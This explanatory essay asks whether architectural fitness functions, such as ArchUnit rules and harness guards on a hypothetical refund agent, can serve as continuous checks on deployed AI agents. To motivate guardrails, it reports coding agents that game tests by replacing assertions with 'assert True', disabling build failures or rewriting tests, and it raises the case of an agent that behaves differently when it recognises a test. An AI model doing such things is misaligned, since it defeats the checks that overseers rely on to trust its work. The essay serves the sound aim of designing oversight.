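# Architectural fitness functions as a model for continuous checks on deployed AI agents

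## What an architectural fitness function is

An architectural fitness function is a check, usually automated, on whether a software system still has a quality its designers care about, such as speed, security, or an orderly internal structure. Software changes constantly, so a system that had the quality in January may have lost it by June without anybody deciding to give it up.

Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua introduced architectural fitness functions in 2017 for ordinary software. Architects now propose the same kind of check for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. Whether the idea also works for agents depends on how these checks work on ordinary software, which is easy to miss because the definition is so broad.

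### Architectural erosion

A program might have three layers. The top layer draws the screens, the middle one applies the company's rules, and the bottom one stores the data. Each layer calls only the layer directly beneath it. Architects build systems this way to limit how much code a change affects. If the team replaces the database, it has to rewrite the bottom layer and perhaps part of the middle one, but not the top one.

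*Building Evolutionary Architectures* (Ford, Parsons and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a design gradually breaks down. Developers who work on reports ask to go straight from the screens to the stored data, because skipping the middle layer makes the reports faster. The request is reasonable and the speedup is real, but the screens now depend on how the database arranges its data, which the layers existed to prevent. After a few dozen such shortcuts, the code no longer follows the layers shown in the diagram. This gradual loss is called architectural erosion, though Ford and colleagues also use the older programmers' term "bit rot".

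The traditional defence is human review, in which an architect reads proposed changes and rejects the bad ones. Ford and colleagues think this cannot keep up, since modern software has thousands or millions of parts, any of which may change and affect others. Programmers had already used automated tests to address this problem for features, but few had done the same for structure. *The Up-and-Running Guide to Architectural Fitness Functions* (2023) observes that people are used to testing code but not architecture.

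### The definition and its source

In the original definition, a fitness function is anything that gives "an objective integrity assessment" of one or more architectural characteristics. This wording comes from the first edition of the book, in the chapter that appears online as O'Reilly's *Fitness Functions*. An architectural characteristic is a quality of a system apart from its business purpose, such as scalability (the ability to serve more users), latency (the delay before a response) or modularity.

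The 2022 edition stresses that metrics, tests and other verification tools can all serve as fitness functions. Ford and a co-author, writing later for O'Reilly, describe a fitness function as "any mechanism that provides an objective integrity check for architectural characteristics". The Technology Radar, Thoughtworks' regular survey of software techniques, adds that a fitness function may incorporate existing unit tests, metrics and monitors.

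The term names a role rather than a technology. A test that a team wrote years ago becomes a fitness function once the team relies on it to protect a characteristic. In the Thoughtworks podcast *Rethinking software governance* (2022), Birgitta Böckeler asked Parsons why anybody needs a word for that. Parsons replied that a common word lets people discuss security, operations and performance on the same level, and weigh the cost of each check against its value. That is a good answer about how organisations make decisions, but calling a check a fitness function does not let it detect anything more.

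The name comes from evolutionary computing, a family of methods that search for good solutions by generating variants and keeping the better ones. Such a search needs a definition of "better", and the fitness function supplies it. In a 2025 podcast from Thoughtworks, Parsons explained this with the travelling-salesman problem. A salesman has a list of cities to visit and wants the order that makes the trip shortest. For an order c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the fitness function is the total distance

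d(c₁, c₂) + d(c₂, c₃) + … + d(cₙ₋₁, cₙ),

and a smaller total is better. A program can try one order, alter it, recompute the sum and see whether the trip got shorter. With many cities it cannot guarantee that it has found the best order. It can only establish that one order beats another.

Defining a fitness function is harder when there are two aims. Parsons gives the example of a production line, where every switch to a different product means retooling, so a factory that wants variety has to give up some throughput. Somebody has to decide how much, because it can't be calculated from a formula. For Parsons, the real work of fitness functions is turning a vague wish or a trade-off into something measurable.

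Like a fitness function in evolutionary computing, an architectural fitness function requires someone to define exactly, in advance, what counts as good. The metaphor is otherwise loose. In evolutionary computing, the function returns a score, which the search uses to select fitter variants. In architecture, people make the changes for their own reasons, and the function often returns only pass or fail.

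### Kinds of fitness function

Ford and colleagues sort fitness functions in several ways at once, so that any given check has a place in each scheme.

An atomic fitness function examines one aspect of the architecture on its own. One example is a test for circular dependencies, where component A uses component B and B uses A. A holistic fitness function examines several aspects together because they interfere with each other. *Engineering incremental change* (Ford, Parsons and Kua, 2017) gives the example of a team that wants to know how tighter security affects scalability. Neither a security test nor a load test alone would show that effect.

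Fitness functions also differ in when they run. A triggered fitness function runs in response to an event, typically when a developer submits a change and starts the deployment pipeline (the automated steps that build, test and release the software). A continual one runs all the time as part of the system. For example, Ford and colleagues describe a tool that keeps calling a company's web services as normal clients would and verifies that each one handles errors correctly.

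Their best-known example, Netflix's Chaos Monkey, is both holistic and continual. Netflix had moved its systems to Amazon's data centres, and its engineers worried about what might go wrong there because they did not control them. So they wrote a program that deliberately increases delays and reduces reliability, which forces every team to build services that can withstand these problems.

A static fitness function has a fixed standard, such as a pass/fail limit on code complexity. A dynamic one has a standard that changes with circumstances. *Notes on Building Evolutionary Architectures*, a practitioner's summary of the book, gives the example of a system that tolerates staler data when it receives more requests.

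Most fitness functions are automated, but some are manual. Parsons's example of a manual check is unplugging a database server to see whether the backup takes over, which a team wouldn't want its pipeline to do unprompted.

### Three checks in detail

**A dependency rule.** ArchUnit is a free library for testing the structure of programs in the Java language. With it, an architect can forbid the reporting developers' shortcut in two lines:

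```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..screens..")
    .should().accessClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..storage..");
```

A class is a unit of Java code, and a package is a named group of classes. The double dots stand for any number of surrounding packages. The rule reads almost like English and runs as an ordinary test. The build compiles the program into bytecode, the instructions that the computer's Java software executes. ArchUnit imports this bytecode and builds a graph of the classes and of every access from one class to another. It then checks whether any class in the screens package accesses a class in the storage package. If one does, the test fails with an error message that repeats the rule and gives the class and line number of the offending call.

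This rule has a hole in it. A developer can place a helper class in some third package, call the helper from a screen, and have the helper call storage. No screen touches storage directly, so the test passes. The documentation page ArchUnit's *Class Architectures* anticipates such detours. Its ready-made rule for layered systems works the other way round, with a list of who may access each layer:

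```java
.whereLayer("Storage").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Business")
```

Now the helper fails as well, because it belongs to no permitted layer. The weaker rule's verdict (the result a check returns) was objective, but the rule covered less than the architect intended.

*Scaling ArchUnit with Nebula ArchRules* (Burns and Yuan, 2026) describes an incident at Netflix in which the maintainers of a shared library removed code they had marked as obsolete years before. They had no good way to see who still depended on it. The company now runs 358 rules like these across more than 5,000 code repositories, and has found nearly a million issues, about 1,000 of which involve high-priority rules. At that scale the checks serve more to locate problems than to block builds, and teams can set how serious a violation must be before it stops a build.

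**Referential integrity across two databases.** Suppose a company keeps customer records and support tickets in one relational database. Every ticket must belong to an existing customer, and the database can enforce this, a guarantee called referential integrity. The team then splits the data into two databases to handle more load. The guarantee is lost because neither database can check the other's records.

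Ford and the co-author at O'Reilly rebuild it as a fitness function. The two services exchange messages through a queue, and the check monitors the length of that queue. When the length drops to zero, no update is in transit between the services, so a comparison is fair. The check then collects the set C of all customer keys (the identifiers of customers) from the customer service, and the set T of all customer keys that appear on tickets from the ticket service. It asserts that

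T ⊆ C,

that is, every customer on a ticket exists. If the assertion fails, some ticket has no owner.

The check compares sets of keys instead of querying both databases because constant queries would slow the system down, whereas it can keep a stored copy of the customer keys, which seldom change. The sets also stay meaningful when somebody rearranges the tables. But the check still depends on many details of the project. If the team adds a third service with its own database, somebody has to rewrite the check, and the two architects concede that such breakages have made these checks less useful to people who oversee many projects from a distance.

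A relational database can refuse the faulty ticket when somebody tries to save it, but the fitness function finds it only afterwards, the next time the queue is empty. On a system so busy that the queue never empties, the fitness function would find nothing.

In both podcasts, Parsons describes a company that used many open-source components. Its lawyer had approved the licence of each, and then asked whether the maintainers would tell the company if they changed the terms. The developers laughed, since maintainers of open-source projects mostly don't know who uses them. But the concern was serious, because a change of terms could oblige the company to publish code that it meant to keep secret.

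The developers solved this by computing a hash of each licence file, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Each build recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If a hash differs, the system emails the lawyer, who reads the new licence and decides whether it is acceptable. The developers then store the new hash.

This is change detection, which tests whether something differs from before without judging whether the difference is good or bad. A corrected comma in a licence triggers the same email as a ruinous new clause. Parsons says that a team today would be tempted to have a language model compare the two texts, but would still have to send the result to the lawyer. The check shows indisputably whether the file is the one the lawyer approved, but a person must still answer the harder question of whether a change is acceptable.

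### What it is not

A unit test checks that a small piece of code does what a feature requires, for instance that a 20 per cent discount on €50 leaves €40 to pay. A fitness function may run in the same testing framework at the same time and look identical on a developer's screen, as the ArchUnit rule does, but it checks an architectural characteristic rather than a feature's behaviour.

Fitness functions are much harder to distinguish from service-level monitoring. A service-level monitor measures a running system, such as the share of requests answered within a second, and usually compares the result with a target. Scott Shaw, Böckeler's co-host in 2022, found fitness functions very similar to such targets, and Ford, Parsons and Kua accept monitoring tools as fitness functions. Several of the sample checks in Thoughtworks' *Fitness function-driven development* look just like service-level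 targets, such as an error rate below 1 per cent for a new deployment or a transaction that finishes in under 10 seconds. It is sensible to treat a monitor with an agreed threshold as one kind of fitness function, but to exclude a graph with no threshold, because two people can look at it and disagree about whether the system is working well.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare many systems, usually by ranking them. Benchmarks resemble fitness functions less closely because their tasks weren't chosen to protect a quality of one company's software. A team can use a benchmark as a fitness function by setting a minimum score for release, but it then needs to argue that the tasks represent the quality it cares about.

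The last related concept is the training reward, a number that a training procedure tries to increase by adjusting a model. It is the closest of these concepts to the fitness function of evolutionary computing, because both are used for selection, and selecting on a score has side effects. An architectural fitness function only flags a problem, and a person decides what to do about it.

### Agreement

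Most of this is vocabulary, but the case for applying the idea to AI agents depends on two of its features.

Parsons says in the 2025 podcast that the most important thing about a fitness function is that "you and I will never disagree ...". This is what she means by "objective". "Maintainable" fails this criterion because two competent developers can read the same code and disagree. A limit on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, meets it because anyone can run the formula. In 2022 Parsons had gone further, calling objectivity the only thing that really matters, ahead even of automation.

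The objectivity criterion doesn't determine which limit to set. Parsons's own example used a complexity limit of 5 in 2022 and 20 in 2025. Both limits are objective because, once architects have settled on a number, they cannot dispute whether the code meets it. They may still argue about which limit is right, and probably should.

A measure can be poor even if everyone agrees on its result. *Fitness function-driven development* gives test coverage above 90 per cent, meaning that tests execute more than 90 per cent of the code, as a rough guide to maintainability. But a team can reach that figure with tests that verify almost nothing, so the code may still be hard to maintain.

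There is also an unstated assumption that running the check twice on the same code gives the same result. It presumably goes unstated because it rarely fails for rules about structure. Without it, two people who each ran the check could disagree in good faith.

### Capability and behaviour

The other feature is Ford's distinction between a system's capabilities and its behaviour. Functional tests measure behaviour, which belongs to the domain the software is about, while fitness functions measure capabilities, which are the architectural characteristics. Ford's example is Parsons's production line, whose throughput Parsons had discussed at length without mentioning what the factory made. Throughput is a capability of the line whether it produces widgets, books or yoga mats.

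Which capabilities matter depends on the business. Parsons once worked on a financial trading system that handled about a hundred transactions a day. Its owners cared more about never losing a message than about speed, which one would expect to come first in trading. The team therefore wrote fitness functions for the system's communications and none for its performance.

According to Ford, functional tests change constantly because features do, but capabilities change slowly, so a fitness function can run in the background and give a warning only when something important breaks. Much of its appeal is that a modest one-time effort gives protection for as long as the requirement lasts.

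The line between behaviour and capabilities is less clear than this suggests. In the same podcast, Parsons proposes a fitness function for bias in a credit-scoring product. The team invents pairs of applicants who are alike except for their sex, and the check fails if the man gets more money than the woman. Ford calls bias a great example. But a credit-scoring product exists to decide who gets how much credit, so by Ford's own distinction this check measures behaviour, even though he reserves the term "fitness function" for checks on capabilities.

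### Agents, models and harnesses

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. On its own it cannot look up an order or move money. To do those things, it needs software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. An AI agent is the model together with this software, and it can act in several steps.

The surrounding software is the harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines it broadly as Agent = Model + Harness. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, also records a narrower sense, in which the harness is only the part that calls the model, handles its requests for tools and determines when to stop, while the instructions and tools are called scaffolding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent harness from an evaluation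 harness, which is used to test agents. Here, "harness" means everything in the agent except the model.

Suppose a customer-support agent, the "refund agent", reads messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its model reads a complaint about a broken kettle and produces a request to look up the order. The harness looks it up and returns the result to the model, which then produces a request for a €40 refund. The harness either sends that request to the payment system or blocks it. The time and cost of this process are capabilities in Ford's sense, while whether the customer should have received the €40 is a matter of behaviour.

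Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent's transcript contains from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside it. This matters for any check on such a system because the refund agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way even if the payment system has no record of the refund.

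## The argument for using fitness functions on AI agents

Parsons and Ford themselves extended fitness functions to AI in a March 2025 podcast (Thoughtworks, 2025). The host, Ken Mugrage, asked how a company can put boundaries around a technology whose models, vendors and prices keep changing. They answered mostly with checks that architects already use.

### Cost, latency and swapping models

Cost is the simplest case. Parsons would multiply the number of transactions by the cost of each and set a limit on the total. The team could also limit the rate of spending and throttle a system that is using up its budget too fast. Latency matters too, because reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Parsons remarks that people like another person to pause before answering, since it suggests thought, but they abandon a slow web page. Cost and latency are also objective,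 since two people who take the same measurement will get the same number.

According to Ford, such checks let a team replace parts quickly. The team puts its model behind an interface so the rest of the software doesn't depend on a particular model. It also writes down how long a reply may take. When a cheaper model comes out, the team swaps it in and runs the checks under realistic conditions to see whether the product still meets its requirements. The same applies to other components, such as a new database that might respond faster but fail to scale.

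One Thoughtworks team tested whether an inexpensive model was good enough by running some of its output through a more expensive model and checking whether the results were close enough. Ford calls this a parity fitness function. It goes beyond checking capabilities to checking the content of the answers, but a cheap model that repeats the expensive model's mistakes will still pass. Parsons and Ford also suggest checks for bias and hallucination.

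Parsons connects these proposals through a general principle of architecture, which is to judge whether a system demonstrates a capability, not how it is implemented. This suits language models, which Ford describes as black boxes that may give different answers to the same input. But some fitness functions do check the implementation. The ArchUnit rule analyzes the code without running it, which is why it can rule out a forbidden call in every future run. A latency monitor measures outcomes, and only for the runs it observed. Anyone who argues from the success of fitness functions on ordinary software has to say whether the argument rests on checks of the code or checks of its behavior when run.

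### Deterministic guardrails

By 2026 the discussion had turned to agents. Ford talked about them with Sam Newman, who writes about distributed systems, at an O'Reilly event, and the architect Luca Mezzalira published an account of the conversation that April. Ford's example was an agent told to make all tests pass. It could do this by replacing a failing test's assertion with `assert True`, which never fails. Newman had just seen a report of an agent that edited the build file so that the build ignored failed steps.

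Longer instructions may not help. Newman mentioned evidence that output gets worse as teams lengthen an agent's context files. Mezzalira concludes that teams need "deterministic guardrails around nondeterministic agents", and that fitness functions are the obvious candidates. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a record of a retreat for senior technologists that June, reports that agents can now produce code far faster than any team can come to trust it.

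O'Reilly's *Architecture as Code to Teach Humans and Agents About Architecture*, by Ford and Mark Richards, explains how a guardrail would work. A model asked for code that handles all 50 US states may write 50 separate branches. If an architect has capped cyclomatic complexity, that code fails the check and the agent has to find a neater solution. Ford and Richards argue that agents can work towards a solution as long as such constraints exist, because the constraints let them determine whether they have succeeded. They distinguish these "foundational constraints" from the behaviour the developer wants.

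"Deterministic" here describes the check, which always gives the same code the same verdict, however erratically an agent produced it. That is enough for code, which stays the same until somebody edits it. Ford's *How to Teach Your Agents About Architecture*, the outline of a two-day workshop, lists fitness functions under guardrails for "agentic behavior", but nearly everything else in the outline concerns the structure of software, such as coupling and copied code. "Agentic behavior" here therefore means the behaviour of an agent writing a program.

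The agent must also be unable to change the guardrail. Mugrage asked an AI tool to restructure an application and expected a test to fail afterwards. The test passed because the tool had rewritten it too. Mugrage thought keeping the test in a separate code base would have prevented this.

### Böckeler's categories

Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* makes the case most carefully. It divides what a team adds to a coding agent into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which examine the result and give the agent feedback so it can correct itself. Either can be computational, where an ordinary program does the work quickly and reliably, or inferential, where a language model interprets the material. For example, an ArchUnit test is a computational sensor, while a code review by a second model is an inferential one.

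Böckeler then distinguishes three kinds of harness by what they regulate. A maintainability harness keeps the code easy to change. An architecture fitness harness, which Böckeler equates with fitness functions, protects characteristics such as performance. A behaviour harness would ensure that the application does what people need it to do, and Böckeler calls it "the elephant in the room". Most teams that give their agents a lot of freedom write a specification, let the agent write the tests along with the code, check that the tests pass and then try the application by hand. Böckeler thinks this puts too much faith in the agent's tests.

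There is some evidence that the easier categories work. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes adding dependency rules, much like the ArchUnit rule, to a small internal dashboard that an agent was building. The agent broke the rules a handful of times and corrected itself after reading the error messages. This is one developer's experience with one application, and the rules could check only imports, file names and folders.

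Behaviour has been harder to check. In July 2026 Böckeler told SE Radio, a podcast for software engineers, that functional correctness was still largely unsolved, because every test can pass while testing for something nobody wanted. On a Thoughtworks podcast Böckeler called such test suites half inferential "in computational clothing", since they pass or fail like any other tests but a language model determined what they test. In November, Fowler (2026) announced in *Recent Changes* a proposal by Matteo Vaccari to move tests out of code and into data, which is easier for people to read and for teams to protect from the agent.

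### From code to conduct

Böckeler writes about the code that agents produce, and Ford and Newman mostly do too. Once a team accepts that code, the coding agent's job is over, and an ordinary program runs in production. The refund agent's model, by contrast, runs again on every message, and its output goes to a customer or a payment system instead of a reviewer.

Much of the argument still applies to agents. The refund agent's harness is ordinary software, so dependency rules and load tests work on it unchanged. The distinction between computational and inferential checks also holds. A program can compare a refund with a limit, but a person or a model has to read a reply to judge whether it misleads. Böckeler's warning about behaviour applies too, probably with more force, because a deployed agent's behaviour is the whole product.

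The pause between producing something and using it does not carry over from the coding agent to the refund agent. A coding agent can break a rule, read the error and try again before anyone is affected. The refund agent can do so only if its harness holds back the reply or the payment until a check has finished. Without that delay, a sensor detects a mistaken payment only after the money has been sent. Some companies do hold back output for checks. Fowler reports that in large firms a single customer request may trigger a dozen calls to other models, which examine the input and verify the output.

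Architects who write about deployed agents are less confident than those who write about coding agents. LeadDev's *The architecture gap your AI agent will expose* (2026) warns that agents "fail unpredictably" and advises companies to define which parts of their systems an agent may write to. InfoQ's *The Oil and Water Moment in AI Architecture* argues that guardrails for procedural software don't automatically apply to AI systems, especially when agents combine tools as they go. This warning is fair, but it leaves open which guardrails do apply, and to which properties.

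### Four properties of the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent works for an online shop, and the shop wants four things from it:

1. It issues no refund above €200 without a person's approval.
2. It sends 95% of its replies within ten seconds.
3. It applies the refund policy correctly in at least 95% of cases.
4. It does not flatter or mislead customers.

By Ford's distinction, only the response time is a capability, and the other three properties are behaviour. Yet the €200 limit looks like the easiest of the four to enforce, because the harness can compare each amount with 200 and hold back anything larger. Ford's distinction therefore doesn't quite separate what a team can check easily from what it can't.

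The targets for speed and policy are both 95%, but speed is easier to check. A clock can show whether a reply took ten seconds. To decide whether a refund was correct, somebody has to read the complaint, look up the order and interpret the policy, and two experienced employees may interpret it differently. Flattery has no numerical target, and a reply can be polite and accurate in every sentence but still leave the customer with a false impression.

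### The argument as five premises

In the 2025 Thoughtworks podcast, Parsons says that with fitness functions, nobody has to think about a characteristic until its check fails. This would be their most valuable benefit for agents. Parsons, Ford and Böckeler do not list what must be true for an agent's owner to get this benefit. The following argument is a reconstruction that none of them has stated or endorsed.

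1. (Coverage) What the check inspects settles the cases it does not inspect.
2. (Repeatability) An unchanged system gets the same verdict.
3. (Timing) The property changes only when something triggers a check, or slowly enough for monitoring to catch the change.
4. (Agreement) Competent observers accept the verdict.
5. (Independence) The system does not behave differently because of the check.

Therefore, if the check passes, the agent has the property, and its owner can rely on that until a check fails.

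A proponent could make the weaker claim that a check can be worth running because it sometimes fails, even if its passes prove little. Many of the checks that Parsons and Ford propose would be useful in that way. But people can stop thinking about a property only if the absence of alarms is good evidence that the property holds. Böckeler asks in the harness article whether sensors that never fire indicate high quality or poor detection, and said on SE Radio that a pipeline that was always green would arouse suspicion.

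The ArchUnit rule that stops screens from accessing storage meets all five premises, which is why architects can trust its silence.

ArchUnit's result holds for every customer, even though the check uses no customer cases, because it examines every access in the compiled program and a run can make only the calls that the program contains. (A Java program can also look up classes by name while it runs. This sort of check may miss those lookups, so the architect has to forbid them or accept the gap.) Without this coverage, a pass would describe only the cases in the test. If a refund agent handled 500 sample complaints correctly, the team would need a further argument, presumably a statistical one, to conclude anything about the next complaint.

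The rule gives repeatable results because the same bytecode always yields the same graph of accesses. The refund agent, by contrast, might get a particular complaint right on 80% of attempts. If the team reruns a failed trial up to twice, and the attempts are independent, it will see a pass with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. That pass would show that the agent can handle the complaint, but not that it does so reliably.

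Timing is also straightforward for compiled code. The bytecode changes only when somebody rebuilds the program, and each build runs the rule, so the latest result still holds for the program in production. Other properties of ordinary software need checking even when nobody has changed the code. Böckeler told Thoughtworks that teams scan for vulnerable dependencies on a schedule because the environment changes around the code. If a property can change unnoticed between checks, a pass shows only that it held when it was checked. A check showing that the refund agent applied the policy correctly on Tuesday doesn't establish that it still does on Friday.

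People can also easily agree on the ArchUnit rule's result, because anyone who doubts it can open the file and find the forbidden call. Without that agreement, a pass records only the judgment of the person or model that graded it. For this reason, InfoQ's *Agentic Fitness Functions*, which proposes AI judges for questions of software design, makes new judges advisory at first, while deterministic checks can still block a release.

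Compiled code is so obviously independent of its tests that architects have no reason to mention it. The program contains the same calls whether or not ArchUnit reads them. The people who write the program do respond to the rule, as the architect hopes, and a coding agent may respond by tampering with the test. But the team can put the test where the coding agent can't edit it, and the code being tested still can't react. A deployed agent, however, reads the test case and decides how to respond. If the refund agent treats a message differently because it looks like a test, a pass doesn't establish how the agent treats real customers.

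## Agent properties that structure does fix

The refund agent's €200 limit can hold even if the model behaves differently in tests than with real customers, but only if the shop puts the limit in the right place.

The shop could write the limit into the prompt, the instructions that the harness sends to the model. The model will usually comply. But if it requests a €900 refund anyway, because it misread the order or a customer talked it round, nothing stops the payment. Alternatively, the shop could put the limit into the refund tool, the part of the harness that calls the payment system:

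```java
if (amount > 200 && !approvals.contains(orderId, amount)) {
    return "Needs approval";
}
payments.send(orderId, amount);
```

The program reaches the last line only if the amount is at most €200 or the list of approvals contains this refund, no matter how often the model requests €900 or how it words the request.

### The definition

A structure-fixed property is one that holds for every input because of the program's construction, given stated assumptions about its surroundings. For an agent, "every input" has to include every output of the model, since the harness receives those just as it receives customers' messages. Let H be the harness, x any sequence of messages from outside, and m any sequence of model outputs. A property P is structure-fixed under assumptions A if

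for all x and all m, whenever A holds, the run H(x, m) satisfies P.

If a thief took over the model and chose every word it produced, the limit in the refund tool would still hold, but the limit in the prompt would fail at the thief's first request, even if the real model had obeyed it ten thousand times. Those ten thousand cases are evidence of how often the model obeys the limit, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee that the limit holds.

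The refund tool's limit holds only if no other part of the agent can reach the payment system, the model can't add entries to the list of approvals, and the agent can't edit the tool. If the agent also has a general-purpose tool for running commands, the thief may be able to pay out money without the refund tool.

The `if` statement enforces the limit, and a fitness function can check that the statement is still there and that nothing bypasses it. Ordinary fitness functions are good enough for this. One test requests €200.01 without approval and expects a refusal. An ArchUnit rule covers the other routes through the Java code:

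```java
classes().that().resideInAPackage("..payments..")
    .should().onlyBeAccessed().byAnyPackage("..refundtool..", "..payments..");
```

The shop must also give the payment system's password only to the refund tool, because ArchUnit can't detect a payment that some other program makes.

The fitness function model applies unchanged to properties that structure fixes. The guard's few lines of code determine the outcome for every amount, and checking the same code always gives the same result. Only a new build or a change of permissions can undo the guard, and either can trigger the checks. Anyone who doubts a result can read the code, which works the same way in a test as it does for a customer.

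### Six properties of the harness

Several other useful properties work the same way.

| Property | When the check runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions: the agent can call only the order lookup and the refund tool | Before each tool call | The tool's name and the caller's permissions |
| Schemas: every refund request has an order number and a positive amount | When a request reaches the harness | The names, types and ranges of the fields |
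| Spending caps: refunds and model calls stay within a budget | Before each payment or model call | The cost of the next step and the total so far |
| Pinned versions: production runs the approved prompt, model identifier and tools | At each release and each start-up | The approved list and the running configuration |
| Required log entries: no payment goes out without a record | Before each payment | The log's confirmation that it has stored the entry |
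| Data that may not leave: card details go only to the payment system | Before each outgoing message | The destination and a record of what the agent has read |

Each of these ensures less than its name suggests. A schema, which describes the fields a request must contain, can reject a negative amount but not a well-formed request that names the wrong order. A log entry written before the payment may describe a payment that then fails, so the log may include failed payments but never omits a successful one.

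*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out budgets for agents that delegate work to other agents, with rules that keep the delegated budgets within the original one. Ye and Tan add that stopping a model call midway would need support from the model provider. Spending can therefore exceed a cap by the cost of one call, unless the harness reserves the highest possible cost in advance.

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes pinning versions with a release manifest, which lists the exact prompts, model identifiers, tool schemas and other parts that a team deploys together. If a provider retires a model, the team treats the replacement as a new release and runs the checks again. The manifest fixes which model the agent requests, but not how that model will behave.

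Preventing data leaks is the hardest of the six properties to enforce. A filter that searches messages for card numbers will miss a number that the model spells out in words. The harness can instead restrict where messages go, blocking all except those to the payment system once the agent has read card details. This is crude and may end the conversation with the customer, but it works however the model phrases the details.

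### What a monitor can enforce

Most of these checks monitor the agent while it runs and stop it before it takes a forbidden step. Computer scientists worked out the limits of such monitors long before language-model agents existed.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction between safety and liveness properties precise in the 1980s. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. "No refund above €200 goes out without approval" is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every approved refund is eventually paid". No finite record can show that an agent has violated this property, because the payment might still come later.

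Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor applies some test T to the run so far, and its position imposes three conditions:

1. It observes only one run, so the policy must amount to every run passing T on its own.
2. It can't foresee the rest of the run, so if T rejects a beginning, it must reject every continuation of that beginning too.
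3. It has to act at some point, so if T rejects a run, it must already reject some finite beginning of that run.

Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. No monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" at the first read. That state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. The rule about card details works the same way.

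A second example in the same paper concerns a seller who must do nothing but deliver once a customer has paid. A monitor can enforce that, yet the seller can still stop work altogether and deliver nothing. In the same way, the harness can prevent the refund agent from closing a case before it pays an approved refund, but halting the agent won't get the refund paid. (A harness that makes the payment itself can do better, but then it is doing the work instead of monitoring it.)

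Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. "Every approved refund is paid within 24 hours" can be violated at a definite moment. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a limit in seconds, because it can't stop the clock. It can enforce a limit in execution steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. A fitness function can check a limit in seconds, because it only has to detect the late refund, and a timestamp is enough for that.

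A program can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. A refund tool that rejects every request passes every check on the €200 limit. Schneider warns that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one, but may also forbid acceptable runs. The shop therefore also needs to measure the tool's usefulness, for example by tracking the share of requests it refuses.

Some requirements do not concern single runs at all. Suppose two customers send the same complaint about the same kettle, and the agent pays a man €40 and a woman nothing. If the refund policy leaves room for discretion, each conversation may be acceptable on its own. Only the comparison reveals the problem. Equal treatment can be written as

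for all runs r and s, if r and s differ only in the customer's sex, then refund(r) = refund(s),

and no single run can violate it. Parsons's check for bias in credit scoring used invented pairs of applicants for this reason.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their name. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies it can depend on all its runs together. Examples in the paper include secure information flow and service-level agreements. The shop's target of answering 95% of messages within ten seconds is also a hyperproperty, since one slow reply doesn't violate it.

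The requirement is about how the agent would have treated the woman had she been a man. The shop's history would not show this, even if the shop counted it all as a single run so that a monitor could compare the two customers.

A monitor can sometimes guarantee a hyperproperty by enforcing a stricter rule that implies it. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. The refund agent's harness could withhold the customer's name and title from the model, so that refunds can't depend on those fields. But customers also sign their messages and mention their husbands, so the harness would have to remove much more, perhaps including details the agent needs.

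### Contracts and control layers

Several designs published in 2026 apply these ideas to agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's method of stating what each part of a program requires and guarantees. An agent's contract lists preconditions that must hold before it starts, invariants that must hold throughout, limits on actions such as spending, and steps for recovery. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps.

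Bhardwaj classes hard constraints as safety properties, but the contract guarantees only that the agent will keep them all with probability at least p. The difference between this and a property fixed by structure grows with the length of the session. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A guard that works at every step prevents violations however long the session is.

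Bhardwaj first tested the contract software on 200 synthetic records of agent sessions, and it found every planted violation. No model ran in that test, so it shows only that the software applies the contracts as written. Bhardwaj then ran seven models as financial advisers in 420 sessions, half with a contract and half without. The contract's rules went into the prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, and the software logged hard violations without blocking them.

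On average, the models satisfied 97.3% of hard constraints with a contract and 96.1% without one. The improvement was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. Mistral Large 3 improved the most, from 83.8% to 88.2%, but still violated hard constraints about four times per session. These results are useful for judging how well models obey rules in a prompt, but they provide very little evidence about guards like the one in the refund tool, because the experiment didn't include any.

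The paper's main result is harder to accept. Sessions with a contract had about six soft violations each, compared with 0.1 in sessions without one. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts make hidden violations visible, but also reports that the same evaluator graded both groups, so visibility can't easily explain the gap. The contracts may have made the agents worse at following the soft rules, or the grading may have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

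Song's method moves authority out of the prompt: "The model proposes actions; the external control environment authorizes and executes them." If an action needs approval, the control environment saves the agent's state and waits for a person. Two ordinary tests check that the agent halts before it affects the outside world and that it resumes correctly whether the person approves or refuses. Both belong to the first of Song's four tiers of tests, which checks the code around the model using canned model responses. The other three tiers test behaviour by evaluating the model's own responses.

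The evidence for Song's method is limited so far. One case study uses no language model, and the other uses numbers that Song says are invented for illustration. A controlled study with a real model is still to come.

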